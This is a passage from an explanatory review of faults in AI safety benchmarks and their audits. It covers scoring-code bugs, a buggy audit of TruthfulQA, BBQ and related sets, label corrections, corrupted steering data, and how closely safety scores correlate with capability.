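Some evidence about missed faults comes from outside the safety field. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, fixed 21 faults without having seen the audit, which had independently found 14 of them. For two scientific benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used lists of known faults from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the paper on a rival auditor called BenchGuard. Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of 24 faults in one benchmark and 10 of 12 in the other. A version of BenchGuard using the same model found 13 and 10.

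The second of these results probably overstates how well AI auditors find faults. Tu and colleagues report that BenchGuard identified 12 faults in that benchmark that the benchmark's authors then confirmed, and these appear to be the 12 on the list. A list that one AI auditor helped to compile will tend to contain the kinds of fault that AI auditors notice.

All the safety results also come from the auditor's static mode, in which it reads the task but doesn't see any model attempt it. It can instead read recordings of attempts, which show problems such as a program that crashes halfway through. In benchmarks checked both ways, the static mode flagged on average only 53% of the major faults found with recordings. It missed the rest or rated them as less serious. Wang and colleagues see the 53% overlap as support for static audits.

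Other automated audits need human help too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) covers benchmarks in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Language models caught most of the errors but also raised many false alarms, so the paper recommends running simple rule-based checks first, then a model, and leaving the final decision to people. *AgentSuite* (2026) describes a similar mix of rules and model review, which looks for mismatches between a task's request, tools, expected answer and scoring. Some findings in Lean come with a computer-checked proof that the problem as stated can't be solved, but safety audits have no equivalent way to prove that a prompt about lock-picking, for example, has the wrong label.

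Fewer false alarms don't necessarily mean a better auditor. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tests whether three open-weight models judge a piece of reasoning differently depending on who will repair it next. A model that becomes reluctant to flag anything will raise fewer false alarms, but it will also miss more errors. The researchers therefore tested every condition on both correct and incorrect reasoning and combined the results into a standard measure of discrimination:

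d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

An auditor's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones can be measured by d′, which equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the auditor flags, the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose an auditor flags 80% of faulty items and 20% of sound ones, so d′ is about 1.7. After a change to its instructions, it flags 61% of faulty items and 8% of sound ones. The false alarm rate has fallen by more than half, but d′ is still about 1.7. The auditor has become more lenient, but it is no better at telling faulty items from sound ones.

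### Faults in the scoring code

Many evaluation faults are programming errors, and a single line of code can change a safety score more than switching to a new model does. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes one such line in a program that tested models inside several agent frameworks. If other methods failed to find the model's answer, the program searched for a standalone capital letter. This kind of search can mistake the "I" in "I think the answer is B" for the answer. Relying on it introduced errors of 32 to 41 percentage points, enough to distort the ranking of the frameworks.

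The same researchers found a second problem in their BBQ data, where the answer options were stored separately from the questions. The program sent only the questions, so the models never saw the "unknown" option. Anthropic's earlier post *evaluating ai systems* (2023) reports that the company's staff found bugs in BBQ-lite, a variant of BBQ distributed with a large collection of tests.

Errors like these are more likely when users have to patch the code before running it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the code of 31 benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination. Only 39% of the repositories ran without modification, and 16% had a flawless installation guide. Two teams that repair the same code differently may run different tests under the same name. Researchers were more likely to adopt a benchmark if its authors were prominent or its code ran, but code quality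 made no clear difference.

The same responses can get different scores depending on an arbitrary choice, such as how to count answers that the scoring program can't read. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, compares two ways of counting them. If the program can read 88 of 200 answers and 66 of those are right, the score is 75% when the unreadable answers are left out and 33% when they are counted as wrong.

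### Five failures in one audit

The code that audits a benchmark can have the same faults as the code that runs it. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe such faults in their own audit of TruthfulQA, BBQ, ToxiGen, CrowS-Pairs and XSTest. They tested two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 items from each benchmark, which gave ten results.

Their audit edits test items and measures how much the scores move. Some edits change only the format, such as the style of the option labels, and some reword the text without changing its meaning. Neither should matter much. A third kind changes what the benchmark tests, for example by replacing a safe request with an unsafe one that looks similar. The main statistic compares the size of these effects:

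ratio = change from the third kind / the larger change from the other two

The denominator is never less than 0.01, which keeps the ratio finite. A ratio well above 1 is meant to show that the score changes more with an item's substance than with its wording.

The first failure was that some edits never reached the scorer. Li and colleagues had changed the style of the option labels and corrected one file so that the new style would appear in the prompt. A second file, which built the prompts used for scoring, did not apply the new style. As a result, 100% of these format edits to TruthfulQA and BBQ had no effect on the scored prompts. In a check on the corrected file, the figures had been only 0.2% and 1.8% respectively. An edit that doesn't reach the model can't change its score, so the benchmark can look stable even if it isn't.

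The audit next used a parser that could read only 44% of Qwen's answers to TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong. When an edit changed how Qwen phrased its answers, the share of readable answers changed too, so the audit was partly measuring what its parser could read. The corrected audit compared the probabilities that Qwen assigned to the answer options instead of parsing its written answers.

The third failure was scoring that didn't follow the benchmark's own rules. For CrowS-Pairs, the program counted the more stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct answer. Mistral scored 99%, which looked like fairness but meant that it almost always preferred the stereotype. For TruthfulQA, the program listed the correct options first, and Qwen got a perfect score on an early run because the scoring favoured early positions. For ToxiGen, the program looked for two words among the model's 50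 most probable next words. Usually neither was among them, so both words got a probability of zero and the program fell back on the more common label, which made ordinary edits appear to have no effect. The researchers had introduced this last bug while repairing the first failure.

The fourth mistake affects margins of error. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the data and recalculating the result each time. Each draw should keep an item together with its edited versions. If the program draws them separately, it may compare easy originals with edits of harder items, which adds differences that the edits didn't cause. The evidence for this mistake is weaker than for the others. It consists of one result from a Llama model that the researchers later dropped, with a ratio of about 9.5 and an interval 26.4 wide, and they had no direct before-and-after comparison.

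The fifth failure is a mistake of interpretation. When an edit swaps the social groups in a BBQ question, a fair model should keep giving the equivalent answer. Qwen's score didn't change, so its ratio was zero, which would normally suggest a broken benchmark but could also mean a perfectly fair model. Its original score of 34% was close to what guessing among three options would produce, so it may not have been able to do the task.

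After the repairs, the verdict changed for seven of the ten results. Li and colleagues then put all ten through six checks: whether edits reach the scorer, whether the model beats guessing, whether the denominator is large enough, whether the bootstrap keeps pairs together, whether the edits should raise scores or leave them unchanged, and whether each repair has its own test.

| Verdict | Results | Main reason |
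|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | CrowS-Pairs (both models), BBQ (Mistral) | Edits missed the scored text, or the ratio didn't suit the benchmark |
| Scorer not validated | ToxiGen (both models), XSTest (Qwen) | Nobody had compared the scorer with human judgement |
| Failed a numerical check | BBQ (Qwen), XSTest (Mistral) | Original score too close to guessing |
| Exploratory | TruthfulQA (both models) | Passed every check then in operation |
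| Confirmed | None | Two of the six checks were still only proposals |

A result had to pass all six checks to be confirmed, and two of the checks weren't fully in operation, so no result could have been confirmed. The zero in the last row is therefore not evidence against the five benchmarks, as Li and colleagues note.

Even the two TruthfulQA results look suspicious. Their ratios are high, at 13.0 for Qwen and 8.3 for Mistral, because the average change from the third kind of edit was exactly 1.000 for both. That means every item went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, under every such edit. Models that originally got about half the questions right would hardly do this by understanding the edits. It is what would happen if the program reversed the answer key and the models kept giving the same answers. An earlier version of the audit did reverse the key, and the paper lists this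 as replaced. The repair may not have taken effect, which would be another case of the first failure. (Li and colleagues warn in general terms that a large change could come from an undetected scoring error.)

### What to ask before trusting an audit

A case study of two models can't show how common these failures are, but it does show that a plausible number isn't evidence of a working audit, so a reader should ask how the auditors tested their own tools. *Veritas* (2026) describes an AI auditor that checks scoring programs. As a control, its developers ran it on one program written to be correct and another with a planted fault, which is a good test because a useful auditor should flag only the faulty one. A second agent also tried to refute each finding. For 70 findings, the developers ran a counterexample on real reference data, which is stronger evidence than a second model's opinion.

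The percentage of faulty tasks does not show whether the faults make scoring too lenient or too strict. Of the 158 findings that survived review in *Veritas*, 91 concerned scoring that was too lenient and 29 concerned scoring that was too strict. In one genetics task, the program calculated precision only over the genes that belonged in the answer, so naming extra genes did not lower the score. In a safety test, scoring that is too lenient could pass unsafe responses, and scoring that is too strict could fail safe ones.

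A human check should cover the same kind of benchmark as the headline figure and include tasks that the auditor did not flag. Suppose an auditor flags 300 of 1,000 safety items, and human reviewers find that 70% of the flags are correct and 10% of the unflagged items are faulty. The total number of faulty items is then about 280, which is close to the auditor's count, but the auditor flagged only 210 of them, so repairing just the flagged items would leave 70 faulty items in the benchmark.

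For audits that edit items and rescore them, the most useful evidence is a sample of the exact prompts and raw outputs, along with the share of answers that the program could read. Li and colleagues also want auditors to publish how they found each bug, what wrong number it produced, how much the fix changed that number, and whether the fix introduced another bug. Li and colleagues found their own ToxiGen error only because they inspected the probabilities after a rerun.

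Wang and colleagues point out that somebody could drop flagged tasks selectively to raise a model's score. They published all their findings with the supporting evidence so that others can contest them, and they chose not to release a cleaned leaderboard. A developer who removes faulty tasks should set the removal rule before looking at which ones its own model failed.

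## Whether published findings hold on repaired data

Faulty items in a dataset can invalidate one conclusion drawn from it but not another. Researchers mostly use safety datasets to support four kinds of claim: the absolute rate at which a model fails, a ranking of several models, a change over time, and the effect of a method, such as a new kind of safety training.

### How faults affect each kind of claim

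Suppose a test has 200 requests labelled harmful, but 20 of them are harmless. Model A answers all 20 harmless requests and 10 of the 180 harmful ones, so its reported unsafe rate is 15% and its true rate is 5.6%. Model B answers the same 20 and 30 of the harmful ones, so its reported rate is 25% and its true rate is 16.7%. The labelling errors greatly inflate both reported rates, but the test still ranks the models correctly.

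The ranking does not hold when models respond differently to the mislabelled items, as in the false refusal test where the worse of two models ranked higher because of wrong labels.

Testing a model on the same items before and after a method is applied cancels such faults only if the method leaves the model's behaviour on the faulty items unchanged. If extra training makes model A refuse the 20 harmless requests while it still answers the same 10 harmful ones, its reported rate falls from 15% to 5%, but the model is no safer.

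Leaks weaken claims about change over time the most, because a developer can train next year's model to refuse the leaked requests, and correcting the labels wouldn't reveal this.

Repairing a dataset often changes models' rates more than their rankings. When Jin and colleagues counted each group of near-duplicates in FUSE only once, one model's rate moved by more than five points, but the order of the 12 models hardly changed.

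### Model rankings on the cleaned TruthfulQA

Namjoo and colleagues tested a ranking directly by scoring 14 open models on all 790 two-option TruthfulQA pairs and on the 476 left after they removed most of the wording cues. The models were distilgpt2, gpt2-large, bloom-560m, TinyLlama, SmolLM2, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B, two sizes each of Pythia and OPT, and three sizes of Qwen2.5, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

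The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.915, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.99. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models keep their order, was 0.827. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so about eight pairs switched order.

Some agreement was guaranteed because the cleaned set's 476 pairs all come from the full set of 790. For comparison, the researchers drew 50 random subsets of 476 pairs, which had an average Spearman correlation of 0.961 with the full set. About 8% of these subsets had a lower correlation than the cleaned set. Pruning therefore changed the ranking slightly more than random deletion usually does, but not by enough to rule out chance.

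This is good evidence that the cues didn't determine the order of these 14 models. It doesn't cover the large commercial chatbots whose scores get the most attention. It also isn't evidence about absolute rates, because all 14 scores could fall without changing the order.

The cues matter more when people train on TruthfulQA. The table gives fuller results from Namjoo and colleagues' reversed-wording test for the five truth detectors that improved significantly after cleaning and one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%.

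| Detector based on | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on 476 random pairs | Trained on 476 cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

Cleaning made no clear difference on naturally worded pairs, so a published claim that a detector trained on TruthfulQA recognises truth could be true for ordinary text but false for text worded against the pattern.

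### Filters retrained on corrected labels

Zhu and colleagues tested whether their label corrections produce better content filters. They trained filters based on two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, once with the original labels and once with the corrected ones. The table shows the BERT results, measured by F1 for the comments and accuracy for the conversations.

| Data | Each filter tested on its own kind of labels | Both tested where the labels agree |
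|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 69.8 → 73.5 | 72.5 → 74.3 |
| Severe toxicity | 7.9 → 46.5 | 8.3 → 26.5 |
| Obscenity | 53.2 → 50.9 | 54.4 → 55.5 |
| Threats | 34.2 → 60.8 | 37.6 → 51.0 |
| BeaverTails | 88.4 → 92.1 | 91.6 → 92.1 |
| SafeRLHF | 86.0 → 91.4 | 90.2 → 91.3 |

The middle column mixes two effects, because the correction changed the test data as well as the training data. In the last column, both filters are tested on the same items, and most of the gains are smaller. On BeaverTails, the gain falls from 3.7 points to 0.4, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the cleaner test. This fits a warning in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) that errors in test labels, which researchers seldom acknowledge, do at least as much harm as errors in training labels.

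The last column may still make the corrected labels look better than they are, since it leaves out every item on which the software might have made a mistake. In a third test, on the 2,000 comments that human annotators had reread, the toxicity F1 rose from 47.3 to 53.9 for BERT and from 41.3 to 55.2 for GPT-2. This is the best evidence that the corrections helped, although it covers only one kind of label and over-represents flagged comments.

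Zhu and colleagues didn't retrain a chatbot, so their results don't show whether the harmlessness gains developers report from such data would hold on corrected data. Neither they nor Namjoo and colleagues compared successive generations of a product, so neither study can support a claim about change over time.

### Inference-time intervention and its successors

One influential method depends on TruthfulQA for both its training data and its main test. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make models more truthful by changing the models' internal activity as they write. The researchers turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, ran these through a model, and recorded the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words. They picked the 48 heads whose output best separated true answers from false ones. For each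 head, they calculated the vector from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. As the model writes a new answer, the method adds a multiple of that vector to the head's output.

With this method, the share of answers from a model called Alpaca that were both true and informative rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The multiple-choice flaw doesn't affect this figure, because Alpaca generated its own answers and a judge model rated them. Li and colleagues also reported that multiple-choice accuracy rose from 27.8% to 31.9%. They calculated it from the probability of each answer given the question, without presenting the options together, so the model couldn't pick the odd one out.

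The negation cue is harder to dismiss, because the vector may partly represent denial. A model pushed towards denial would also do better when it writes its own answers to questions about misconceptions. Another result suggests that learning the style of the test can raise scores a lot. Putting example answers in the prompt raised the score of the base model, LLaMA-7B, from 30.5% to 49.5%, while the intervention raised it to 43.5%. Both methods used 5% of the questions.

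The main evidence against this explanation is that the same vectors helped a little on other tests. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where a habit of denial should help little. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it rose from 46.6% to 51.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between one true and one false answer.

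Rebuilding the vectors from the 476 cleaned pairs would help settle the question. Nobody seems to have published that experiment, or a rerun of the original one on the two-option version, though one could be in another paper's appendix. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reran the method for comparison, but again on TruthfulQA. *LinEAS* (2025), a paper on a newer method, appeared two months after the two-option version but still trained and tested on the original options. It reported gains of up to almost 5 and 7 points on the two multiple-choice scores. *Steer2Edit* (2026) compares the probability of a true answer with that of one plausible false answer, which removes the odd-one-out trick but not the cues in the wording.

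Even without such cues, a vector that works on TruthfulQA may not represent truth in general. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), most domain-specific directions made a Llama model better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but the direction shared across domains made it worse.

Another well-known TruthfulQA result changed because of new models rather than repaired data. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) say that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even models without chat training seem to improve with size. They are unsure what the trend is when such models write their own answers or take the two-option test.

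### Deliberately corrupted steering data

Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and inference-time intervention is one form of it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested how bad the data can get before steering fails. They inserted the faults on purpose, and none of their experiments used TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, nevertheless cite it as evidence that artefacts of how a dataset was made can distort steering.

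Anderson and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of answers for each of six behaviours, such as power seeking. One answer in each pair showed the behaviour and the other did not. They corrupted some of the 800 training pairs in three ways and used the result to steer three small models. Replacing pairs with random characters did little harm. Swapping the two answers in a pair weakened steering considerably once more than 20% of the pairs were swapped. Replacing pairs with examples of another behaviour did the most damage, because it could also introduce that behaviour into the model.

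Simple arithmetic explains why steering tolerates swapped labels. The steering vector is the difference between two averages, so if a random share e of the pairs is swapped,

expected vector = (1 − 2e) × correct vector

With 20% of the pairs swapped, the steering vector still points the right way on average but is only 60% as long. Researchers can largely make up for the lost length by tuning the steering strength.

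A wording cue such as negation is more like the third kind of corruption, because it pulls the vector in a consistent direction. Anderson and colleagues restored most of the lost performance with a more robust average, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre. This average was less reliable when the unwanted behaviour resembled the intended one. It would probably do little about a cue found in a large share of the true answers, since those examples help to define the centre.

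### Safety scores that rise with capability

Even correctly labeled data can support a false claim of progress if scores mostly track capability. *Safetywashing*, published in July 2024, based its measure of capability on 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. This measure captured about 71% of the variation between models. The paper then calculated the measure's Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark, with all scores arranged so that higher meant safer.

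| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral judgements) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, one true option among several | 0.81 |
| BBQ, when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, when the text doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy (flattery of the user) | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | −0.88 |

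The capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average, and by that standard ETHICS and TruthfulQA looked much like capability tests themselves. The researchers concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks had the same problem. The two halves of BBQ gave opposite results, so a developer who reports the half where the text gives the answer may mostly be measuring reading comprehension.

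A high correlation between a safety measure and accuracy across models weakens claims about change over time the most, because next year's model will usually be more capable anyway. Claims about a method tested on one fixed model are less affected. *Safetywashing* accepts that such a measure may still be suitable for comparing techniques on a single model, but recommends against relying on this because people tend to ignore that restriction once a benchmark becomes popular.

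Correlation with capability doesn't by itself make a measure invalid. In a convincing defence of TruthfulQA, Evans and colleagues replied that a good score requires both knowledge and a tendency to tell the truth. If every company trained its models equally well to be truthful, the remaining differences in score would come largely from knowledge, and the test could still have guided that training. They add that models without chat training score well below chat models of similar capability, which wouldn't happen if the test measured only capability.

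Later work shows that correlations between safety and capability scores can depend on the scoring method and the models tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, models judge whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when the R-Judge score averaged performance on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when it counted just the safe records correctly recognised. On the first nine models tested, that second correlation had been 0.85.

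R-Judge's official score, F1, is flawed because it rewards always answering "unsafe". Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that does this scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, across seven models (correlation −0.64) but not across 18 (0.02). They don't treat such disagreement as a sign that either benchmark is invalid, because the two measure different behaviour. After they adjusted for knowledge, AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on StrongREJECT prompts. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this supports using AgentHarm to measure that, but not safety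 in general.
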